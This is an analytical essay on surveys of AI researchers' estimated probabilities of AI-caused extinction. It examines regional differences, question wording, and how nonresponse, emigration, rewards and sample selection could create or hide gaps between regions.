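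The anonymised answers from 2023 are public. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers about timing in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and AI Impacts, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invites anyone to run their own analyses with his code. His project addressed how to turn answers about dates into a combined forecast, a problem that doesn't arise for a single probability of extinction.

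*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) puts the general extinction question to 241 language models and compares their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. It separates the models by their developers' region but treats the researchers as one group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares researchers with the audience at an event at Harvard University, likewise uses only the median and mean of the whole sample.

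None of this work gives a regional share, mean or interval. Calculating them would take little work if the public file includes where respondents studied, but organisations sometimes remove such details to anonymise data.

### The 2024 survey

The December 2024 survey, in which the median rose to 10%, found a mean of 18.3% on the general wording. According to Portfolio, 1,489 people answered across the three wordings, with a mean of 18.2%; 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the American commentator Richard Hanania describes a survey from the same month, almost certainly this one, in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three quarters gave 25% or less.

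Here too, the median rose because the share of researchers answering at least 10% passed one half. Combining the 2023 wordings in the same way gives a share of 46.5% and a mean of about 16.6%, so the share rose by between four and five points and the mean by less than two. The margin of error on the change in the share is about three points, so the rise is probably real, but researchers did not become twice as worried in 14 months.

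Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report that gives the same overall median, breaks down the 2024 answers by region. This coverage therefore contains no replication of the 2023 regional result.

Even a table of regional medians for 2024 might mislead. If the gap in shares were still six points and the Asian-educated proportion of the sample had not changed, about 55% of Asian-educated respondents and about 49% of the others would give at least 10%. The medians would be 10% and 5%, as in 2023. But if just over one in a hundred of the other respondents moved up to 10%, both medians would be 10%, and the regional gap would seem to have vanished even though the gap in shares had barely changed.

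### Do similar answers across regions show that concern is widespread?

Grace and colleagues use the regional results mainly to argue that researchers agree. They write that answers were similar across question wordings, surveys, and regions, and between academia and industry. They take this as "robust evidence" that most AI researchers thought there was a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe.

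The medians are more useful for showing that respondents in every region saw a nontrivial risk than for measuring the gap between regions. A median of 5% or more in every region means that at least half of the respondents educated in each of Asia, Europe and North America gave extinction a probability of at least 5%. If 5% counts as nontrivial, this holds whether the gap between regions is five points or 20. People who cite the Asian median as evidence of a deep regional divide are relying on a difference that the survey team considered small enough to call the regions similar.

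Whether the claim holds depends on the threshold for "nontrivial." At 10%, it fails for the general and 100-year wordings in 2023 and holds by only a point for the loss-of-control wording. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of researchers gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, and the rest gave it less. Individual researchers also differ far more than the regional medians do. In Hanania's figures, the middle half of researchers' estimates runs from 1% to 25%.

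"Robust" is harder to accept because the comparisons are not independent checks. The same project ran all the surveys, and every version of the question asked for a percentage. If that format pushes answers up, it could do so in every region and every year, and the results would still agree. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw example odds for rare events. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may be less easily swayed. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about the subject also gave extinction a higher probability, which is evidence that high answers don't come only from people who have never considered it. But no version of the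 survey question included example odds, so nobody knows whether the regional medians would be similar if it did.

Assigning catastrophe a 5% probability is also somewhat different from being concerned about it. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the people asked attributed others' worries about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% rated AI making false information easier to spread as a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. Many researchers evidently think that catastrophe is possible and worth working to prevent, but worry more about other things. The surveys are good evidence of this for the people who answered, but whether it is also true of AI researchers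 in each region depends on who chose not to answer.

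## Surveys of one country and surveys that ask other questions

Grace and colleagues break down their catastrophe estimates by continent, not by country. Other researchers and journalists have surveyed single countries or smaller international groups. Few of these surveys asked for the probability of extinction, and several included many people who don't work on AI.

### China in 2021

Yi Zeng and Kang Sun, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, asked people in China whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans, and 68.41% said it does. They define strong AI as AI that matches human intelligence in every respect or surpasses it. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun is a research fellow.

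The survey ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021, and Zeng and Sun published the results in 2023. Anyone could answer the 13 questions online. The team shared the link through its own contacts and groups on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and four Chinese scientific organisations invited 63 experts. Zeng and Sun do not state what language the survey was in, but it was almost certainly Chinese, given how it was distributed.

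Fewer than a third of the participants worked in AI, so the figure of 68% mainly reflects the opinions of people outside the field. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, about 146 (14.15%) were AI scholars and about 152 (14.73%) developed AI technology. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other professions.

Zeng and Sun add that people in AI were less likely than the others to see an existential risk, so the share among the 298 AI scholars and developers must be below the overall 68%, though it was probably still a majority. If everyone answered the question, about 706 people said yes. For fewer than half of the AI group to have said yes, more than 76% of everyone else would have had to.

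The 63 invited experts held honours from Chinese computing, automation and AI organisations. Of those who answered, 72.13% saw an existential risk, which matches 44 out of 61. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so this share cannot be reliably distinguished from the 68% for all participants. The experts thought the danger was some way off, and only three of them (4.84%) expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030.

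Many participants who saw an existential risk still supported developing strong AI. Of all participants, 68.4% saw such a risk and 77.13% thought people should develop strong AI, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 45.5% held both views (68.4 + 77.1 − 100). About 69% also thought that strong AI could live in harmony with humans. Many participants apparently considered the danger possible but manageable or fairly unlikely.

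A direct comparison with another country would need a survey that put the same yes-or-no question to researchers there. Zeng and Sun attempt a comparison on timing and conclude that Chinese participants expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere, although in the 2016 AI Impacts survey Chinese-educated respondents gave much earlier forecasts than American-educated ones. Zeng and Sun base their conclusion on two figures that measure different things. In their survey, 89.08% of participants chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, which includes everyone who thinks strong AI will come eventually. In Toby Walsh's survey, AI experts gave a 90% chance of human-level machines by 2109. The most popular date in the Chinese survey was 2050.

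### Students in Beijing in 2024

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found much less concern among 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They advertised the survey in April 2024 on "Treehole" platforms, online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid participants between 3 and 20 yuan. The questions were in Chinese. The respondents were not AI researchers, though some may become researchers.

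Three of the questions concern catastrophe:

- Asked "In your opinion, what are the most likely causes of human extinction?", the students ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.
- Asked how worried they were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race", 17.32% agreed or strongly agreed, 63.71% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.
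- Asked "Which risks posed by AI do you find the most concerning?", more students put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance and loss of privacy.

The students put AI last among the causes of extinction, but they put extinction near the top of the dangers of AI. Both results can be true, because the students were comparing AI with nuclear war in the first question and extinction with misinformation and bias in the second. Quoting only one result would make them look either unconcerned or alarmed.

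Corvino and Li took most of their wording from American polls so that they could compare the two countries. American adults had also ranked AI last among the causes of extinction. But the comparison is between students at two elite universities and a cross-section of adults, and it includes no researchers. Corvino and Li also misread the earlier Chinese survey, reporting that around 90% of participants expected strong AI only after 2120.

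The difference between the two Chinese surveys, 68% in 2021 and 17% in 2024, may not mean that the share of people who see an existential threat fell. The surveys had different respondents, and ChatGPT was released between them. The questions also differed in what a person had to believe before agreeing.

### Rankings, agreement and probabilities

Suppose each person agrees that AI is an existential threat only if their estimate of the probability of catastrophe is at least some personal threshold. An agreement question shows whether the estimate reaches the threshold, but not the value of either. If the wording of the question makes people set a higher threshold, fewer of them will agree, even if their estimates have not changed.

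The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows how large this effect could be, because its respondents did give probabilities. Portfolio reports the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% and at least 25%. The first row below is calculated from Richard Hanania's figure that a quarter gave 1% or less.

| Probability a person must hold before agreeing | Share who would agree |
|---|---|
| More than 1% | about 75% |
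| At least 10% | 51% |
| At least 25% | 26% |

The same opinions produce either 75% or 26% agreement, a difference of 49 points, and the two Chinese results differ by 51. A person who thinks the chance is 2% can reasonably answer yes when asked whether strong AI "poses existential risks", since 2% is a risk, but being worried requires more than believing that some risk exists. A gap of 51 points is therefore possible with little or no difference in opinion, though this doesn't prove that the students of 2024 held the same views as the participants of 2021.

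Rankings don't show how large each estimate is. A student who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and each of four other causes 6% would rank AI last. Another who gives AI 1% and each of the others 0.1% would rank it first, even though the first student's estimate for AI is five times as high. Researchers in a country where AI ranks low may therefore be more worried about it than researchers in a country where it ranks high, if they are also more worried about everything else.

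Of the three formats, only a probability question can be used to compare how likely researchers in two countries think catastrophe is. Probabilities have problems too, including the sensitivity to wording found in the AI Impacts surveys, but 10% is the same number in every country. An agreement question can show a difference between countries if both surveys use the same words and people in both places apply a similar threshold for agreeing, which is hard to check.

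### One main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of the answers. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was in English only, ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and 3,718 of them answered the question about their main worry.

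Karanam, a member of the team, presented the result to a general audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes further than the survey question can support. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but worried most about misinformation, nobody would name existential risk, and the median catastrophe estimate would still be 10%.

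Some answers in other categories concern the same danger. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12%, although the true share of respondents is probably smaller because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Not all of these answers are about catastrophe, but the figure for existential risk is low partly because the answers are divided among about 50 categories.

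O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that asking for a probability, as the AI Impacts surveys do, treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Answers to their own open question are better evidence of what researchers think about first, because the question doesn't suggest an answer, but much weaker evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is.

The survey covered respondents working in 92 countries, but it compares their worries by gender, sector and attitude rather than by country. The only national comparison found that researchers in the United Kingdom did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue, and it includes no separate figure for existential risk.

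A breakdown by country would probably reveal little about this worry, because so few people named it. Of the 3,765 respondents who gave a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8%, or roughly 300 people, in China. If 3.4% of those in China named existential risk, that would be about ten people, and even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. At the same rate, India's roughly 130 respondents would include four or five who named it.

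The question about the overall balance of AI's risks and benefits would be a better basis for comparing countries, because it had fixed answers. Worldwide, only 9% of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The survey grouped people by where they worked, so a breakdown of this question would allow a comparison by place of work, which the AI Impacts surveys lack, although it would measure general optimism and not estimates of catastrophe.

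### The Cybernews survey

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and its results show several question formats side by side. Its questions included these:

- More than four in ten gave at least a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey.
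- When they had to choose the greatest danger of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 37.9% chose human misuse.
- Asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity, 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative and 48.5% expected it to be good.

A tenth, a fifth or two fifths of these researchers seem to fear disaster, depending on the question. These results are consistent, since a person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still expect a good outcome.

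Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, gives the sample's regional make-up: 43.7% from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. That is 45, 27 and 22 people. Neither article breaks down the answers by region or explains whether "from" refers to nationality, education or workplace. Neither says what language the questionnaire was in or how Cybernews found the researchers.

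With groups of 27 and 22, the margin of error on the difference between an Asian and a North American share would be about 28 points. The difference behind the AI Impacts medians may be as small as six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting six points when the shares are near one half, a survey needs about

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 1,090

people in each region. The Cybernews survey had fewer than a tenth of that number in total.

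The survey that Digital Journal reported in November 2026 is almost certainly the one Cybernews reported. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the Cybernews results, 39.2% wanted to slow it down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%. The two reports should therefore not count as separate evidence.

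### The MIT panel

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did ask its panel of 272 members from 37 countries for probabilities, but it set a much lower bar for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the definition as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single cyberattack could meet that definition if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

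The panel considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause such harm by 2030. The highest estimates, as listed in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, were 21.5% for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. IDM cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 3% over the whole century. The panel's estimates are higher mostly because they are for a loss of $100 billion rather than human extinction.

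News coverage has made the results harder to compare. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. The panel gave a separate estimate for each risk, and the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe cannot be lower than the highest single estimate, 21.5%. If the five highest risks in NDTV Profit's list were independent of each other, it would be

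1 − (0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872) ≈ 63%

They are not independent, since an AI with dangerous capabilities would also make cyberattacks more likely, so the right figure is somewhere in between. Comparing this panel's "10%" with the 10% median of Asian-educated researchers would be meaningless.

The coverage includes no estimates by country, and the panel averaged seven people per country, too few for useful national figures. The Delphi technique the panel used would also make continents difficult to compare. In this technique, experts give their estimates anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their own over several rounds. The panel completed three rounds in late 2025. If experts from Asia and Europe began with different estimates, the exchange could have brought them closer together, so only the first round would show the original gap. The panel also included policy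 advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. MIT's Sloan business school lists the study's co-authors as researchers connected with MIT and the University of Queensland in Australia.

### Fifty Nordic experts

In November 2026, the Swedish daily newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question much closer to the AI Impacts wording. It asked about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, according to *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary by the Swedish news service Omni. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make an estimate.

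The three professors hold an extreme view even among worried researchers. Three people at one university do not represent Nordic opinion, and because they discuss the subject with each other, their views are not independent.

If the three gave 70% and the other 47 gave 2%, the mean would be (3 × 70 + 47 × 2) / 50, or about 6%. Without the three professors it would be 2%, so the newspaper could have tripled the average estimate for the Nordic countries by contacting one department. The median would be 2% either way. If 17 of the 47 declined to give a number, the mean of the remaining answers would rise to about 8% without anyone becoming more worried.

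Choosing different Swedish academics would have given a different impression. Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* reported in September 2026 that Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, called the threat to humanity low but impossible to rule out. It would be just as wrong to treat his answer as the Swedish view.

Omni's summary omits how the newspaper chose the 50 and whether Finnish and Danish respondents received the question in another language. A random sample of 50 from a list of Nordic AI researchers would have a margin of error of about 14 points on any share, but no margin can be calculated if journalists picked the group by hand. The answers show that some Nordic academics disagree strongly with each other, but they cannot be compared with a figure for Asia or North America because they don't show how common each view is.

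### Greek researchers in 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One group was the full membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. They invited about 250 members, and 26 answered.

The question was nearly identical to the five-outcome question in the later AI Impacts surveys, so in this respect the comparison is better than any other in this section. On average, the Greek members gave a 6% probability to HLMI having an extremely bad outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. The average was 8% among 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

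The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors were two points apart. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the Greek average would be 12/√26, or more than two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups with a special interest in general AI gave far higher estimates than either. Professional group mattered much more in this survey than being Greek, although only about 10% of the Greek members responded, and those 26 may not represent the other 224.

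### Countries with no survey

There appears to be no published survey that asks for a catastrophe estimate specifically from AI researchers in Japan, South Korea, India, Germany, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The international surveys include researchers from these places, but as part of a larger region or in numbers too small to analyse.

There is not much more data for the United States and the United Kingdom. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, but according to O'Donovan and colleagues, it asked about AI's effects on society and who should govern AI. The only data for the United Kingdom come from O'Donovan and colleagues' own check on British researchers.

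Neither of the two surveys from China, from 2021 and 2024, provides a probability. The only figure that includes a substantial number of Chinese AI researchers comes from Zeng and Sun, who asked their yes-or-no question more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Nobody yet knows whether AI researchers working in China give catastrophe a higher or lower probability than those working in the United States.

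## How sampling could create or hide regional gaps

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not answer its survey. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results have nonresponse bias. A region whose researchers answer less often than others counts for too little in the worldwide total, although its own figures may be accurate. If worried researchers within a region answer more often than calm ones, that region's figures overstate its concern, and a gap can appear between two regions that actually agree.

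### Fewer answers from Asia

To learn who was less likely to respond to the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. AI Impacts later described this group as people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, so the 84% figure is probably based on the same grouping as the regional forecasts.

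Among respondents to the HLMI question whose region is known, 39% had studied in Asia. If researchers who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, they made up 0.39 / 0.84, or about 46%, of everyone invited. Given the overall response rate of 15%, about 13% of them would have responded, compared with about 17% of everyone else.

Restoring the Asian-educated group to its proper share would bring the worldwide HLMI forecast forward by roughly

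(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years

The 84% is an estimate from fairly small samples, and the true figure could plausibly be from 75% to 95%. Even at 75%, the correction would be only about a year and a half.

The effect on catastrophe estimates is just as small. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The correction would raise the worldwide median from 5% to 10% only if it lifted that share above half, which would require the share among Asian-educated respondents to be about 40 percentage points higher than among everyone else.

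AI Impacts infers from the low Asian response rate that an unbiased survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky". Correcting for the low response rate does shift the results in that direction if Asian-educated researchers who didn't respond think like those who did, but the shift is negligible. Giving all Asian-educated respondents more weight in the world total also doesn't change the regional gap, because the Asian median is calculated only from their answers.

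The 2016 survey had a similar but weaker imbalance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. (The paper counts 352 respondents elsewhere, so the 406 presumably include people who began the survey and gave up.)

| Region of undergraduate study | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
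| Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |
| Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.72 |
| Other | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.00 |
| Unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.07 |

With 352 responses from 1,634 authors, these shares imply a response rate of about 20% for people educated in Asia and 24% for those educated in Europe or North America. Asian-educated researchers were about 91% as likely to respond as authors overall. None of the regional differences is statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out an imbalance as large as the one in 2023. The difference in the Asian share is 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 6.5 points.

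### When worried people answer more often

Suppose a region has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 400 would put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or higher and 600 would put it lower. The first group is 1.5 times as likely to answer a survey, with a response rate of 18.75% compared with 12.5% for the second. The survey then receives 75 answers from each group, so 50% of respondents give a probability of at least 10%, although only 40% of the region's researchers would.

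In another region with the same opinions, 15% of both worried and calm researchers might respond. The survey would then receive 60 worried answers and 90 calm ones, so the recorded worried share would be the correct 40%. Anyone comparing the two regions would see a ten-point gap that comes entirely from who replied.

Both regions have an overall response rate of 15%, so a comparison of respondents and non-respondents by region, like the one from 2016, would find no difference. Weighting the answers by region would not help either, because all 150 respondents from the distorted region would get the same weight, and half of them would still be worried. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* claims to rule out a large bias only from the characteristics it measured.

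The general rule is simplest with odds, meaning the share of worried people divided by the share of calm ones. If T is the true share, S is the share among respondents, and worried people are k times as likely to respond as calm ones, then

S / (1 − S) = k × T / (1 − T)

In the example, the true odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1, which is a share of 50%.

Under this rule, a small amount of selective response could produce the 2023 result. If the regional medians combine all three extinction wordings, the smallest gap they allow is 50% of Asian-educated respondents giving at least 10%, compared with about 44% of everyone else. Those shares are odds of 1.00 and 0.79, a ratio of 1.26. Even if opinion were the same everywhere, this gap would appear if worried Asian-educated researchers were 1.26 times as likely to respond as calm ones (about 14% against 11%) and opinion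 made no difference to response elsewhere. None of the published comparisons could detect a difference in response rates that small.

Selective response could just as easily hide part of a real gap. If worried researchers outside the Asian-educated group were 1.26 times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true share of worried researchers outside that group would be about 39%, and the real gap would be 11 percentage points.

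Repeating a survey doesn't remove this kind of error. Asian-educated respondents gave earlier HLMI forecasts than North American-educated respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but people who expect HLMI soon could have been more likely to respond in all three years. That would explain the gap only if this tendency was stronger in the Asian-educated group each time.

### Migration and the pooling of countries

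Even if everyone had responded, a gap between people educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere might reveal little about the views of researchers working in Asia. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that many of its Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia when surveyed, though it gives no number.

Suppose half of the Asian-educated respondents have emigrated, and 55% of the emigrants but only 45% of those who stayed put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The group's overall share would be 50%, six points above the 44% among everyone else. But the share among researchers who stayed in Asia would be only one point higher than among everyone else, so emigrants would account for nearly all of the "Asian" gap.

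Foreign doctoral programmes and employers select graduates of Asian universities by grades, publications and English, and the graduates who emigrate also choose to go, so they are not a random sample. People who move to another continent to work on AI may already have had higher expectations of the technology. They may also have changed their minds after arriving, especially if they joined a university or company where colleagues often discuss catastrophe. A survey conducted only after they have moved cannot separate these possibilities.

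Emigrants may also be easier to recruit, since they are more likely to read English comfortably and to live where the reward is available. If so, they make up a larger share of the Asian-educated respondents than of Asian-educated authors overall.

Pooling countries creates a similar problem. In the 2016 HLMI comparison, more than four fifths of the Asian-educated respondents had attended universities in China or India. If half of an Asian group put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, the share could be 50% in every country. It could also be 60% among researchers from China and 40% among those from the rest of Asia, if the two groups were equally large. In that case, a later survey with more Indian and fewer Chinese respondents would show a smaller regional gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

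The definition of "Asia" may also have changed between surveys. In 2016, people who had studied in the Middle East were a separate group and made up 7% of respondents. In 2023, everyone who had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America made up only 4.5% of respondents with a known region. Fewer people who had studied in the Middle East may have responded, or Grace and colleagues may have counted countries such as Israel and Iran as part of Asia.

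Splitting the 2023 answers by country would reveal only large differences. About 960 Asian-educated respondents answered any version of the extinction question, which is too few to detect a six-point gap between countries.

### What a regression would have to hold constant

Researchers educated in different regions may also differ in age, subfield and employer. A regression could separate these differences from the effect of region. Let P be the probability that a respondent puts catastrophe at 10% or more. A suitable model would be

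log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × A + (terms for the other characteristics)

where A is 1 for someone who studied in Asia and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b then measures the remaining difference between people who studied in different places but are alike in the other respects. Those should include the country where they work, their subfield, whether they work in industry or academia, their seniority, their gender and which version of the question they saw. The 2016 regression on HLMI forecasts included only the last three and citation counts.

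A characteristic can explain a regional gap only if it is more common in one region than another and is associated with different opinions. If researchers in one subfield were 15 percentage points more likely than others to estimate at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the subfield's share of the Asian-educated group would have to be 40 points larger than its share of everyone else to produce a six-point gap (0.40 × 15 = 6). A difference that large is unlikely for any single characteristic, although several smaller differences could add up.

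Employer type probably explains little of the regional gap in extinction estimates, since the median was 5% in both industry and academia. Seniority might contribute a little. Among people with at least 20 years in the field, the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance was about ten percentage points lower than in the whole sample. If people with that much experience made up 5% of the Asian-educated group and 15% of everyone else, the difference in seniority would account for about one point of the gap. The effects of subfield and country of work are unknown, because no published regional comparison adjusts for them.

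To separate the effect of education from that of current location, a survey would have to include enough respondents with different combinations of the two. Asian-educated researchers who work in North America are the most useful group. If they answer like their North American colleagues, location probably matters more, but if they answer like researchers still in Asia, upbringing or education is the more likely explanation. The opposite comparison is harder because few people take a first degree in North America and then build a research career in Asia.

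A regression comparing regions should not control for variables through which region might affect researchers' estimates. If growing up in Asia leads people to expect HLMI sooner, and this makes them more worried, controlling for their HLMI forecasts would remove part of the difference the regression is meant to measure. Controlling for respondents' characteristics also doesn't correct for worried people being more willing to respond, unless those characteristics capture the worry.

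### Who receives an invitation

All six venues that AI Impacts has used since 2023 publish in English, so its sample excludes researchers who publish only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The Asian-educated respondents therefore all take part in the international research community. They may have read more of its arguments about catastrophe than colleagues who publish only in Asian languages, which would make their answers a poor guide to opinion among all AI researchers in Asia.

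The survey team also had to find each author's email address. For 2023, it collected about 21,800 names but found working addresses for only 18,459, so about 15% of the authors never received an invitation. Grace and colleagues do not report these losses by region. University addresses often stop working when students graduate, so a region with many recent graduates among its authors could lose more people.

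In 2024, the team invited some people by mistake and had to discard their 472 replies, 23% of the total. Portfolio reported this, but neither it nor AI Impacts's summary page explains the mistake or says where those people had studied. The search may have matched some authors' names with other people's addresses. Such mistakes would be more common in Asia, because many Chinese and Korean researchers share the same name once it is written in Roman letters, but this is a guess.

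Removing the mistaken replies was clearly right, but it probably changed the regional mix of respondents. Suppose people educated in Asia sent 40% of all replies but 60% of the removed ones. Their share would fall to 34%, and with a six-point gap between regions, this would lower the worldwide share giving at least 10% by less than half a point. The gap would change only if the authors who should have received those invitations think differently from the ones who did.

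Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented in the 2024 survey, according to its authors, because their employers publish less at these venues than they used to. Most of those companies are American, but their staff come from many countries, so both the Asian-educated and the North American-educated groups are missing some of these researchers. This would matter more for a comparison by place of work.

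The reward is a more worrying source of regional bias. In 2023, respondents could choose $50, an equivalent gift card or a donation to charity. However, the payment service did not allow some people to receive rewards, and Grace and colleagues warned in the invitation that people in some countries could only choose a donation. They do not name those countries.

Cash rewards attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Without rewards, a larger share of replies may come from people who care about the future of AI, and these are likely to include worried people. If the restrictions affected several Asian countries, they could have made the Asian-educated group look more worried than it is. The size of any effect is unknown. Comparing respondents from countries with and without cash rewards would be a useful check, although those countries differ in many other ways.

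### Do sceptics refuse to take part?

Some researchers object that the survey's questions drive sceptics away. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

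Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior researchers respond more often, and the data support this. In 2023, the response rate among researchers with 1,000 or more citations was 69% of the base rate. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Mitchell also points out that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences.

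Katja Grace replied in the same article that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk. AI Impacts has since given a fuller defence:

- The invitation did not mention risk.
- About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%.
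- People who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not create the worldwide median of 5%, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey out of strong feelings about it. The low drop-out rate is a less convincing answer to Dietterich, because he already knew the survey from previous years and refused before answering any questions.

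AI Impacts has a little direct evidence on why people declined its survey. In 2024, it gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, and 12 people used it. Two mentioned consequences they feared from such research: support for slowing AI progress, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts thinks it possible but unlikely that such motives account for something like 10% of non-respondents, and argues that even then the effect on the results would be small.

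Researchers who refuse to take part because of their opinions may have little effect on the worldwide figures. Suppose 85% of invited researchers don't respond, and a tenth of those, or 8.5% of everyone invited, refuse because of their opinions. If all of them would have given catastrophe less than 10%, and the respondents represent everybody else, the true worldwide share giving at least 10% would be about 42.5%, compared with the 46.5% recorded across the three extinction wordings. The median would still be 5%.

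Where these people studied matters a great deal for the gap between regions. The table shows what the true shares would be, starting from the smallest gap that the published medians allow.

| Where the refusing sceptics studied | Asian-educated giving at least 10% | Everyone else giving at least 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such sceptics (as recorded) | 50.0% | 44.3% | 5.7 |
| Equally common in both groups | 45.8% | 40.5% | 5.3 |
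| All outside Asia | 50.0% | 37.2% | 12.8 |
| All in Asia | 40.8% | 44.3% | −3.4 |

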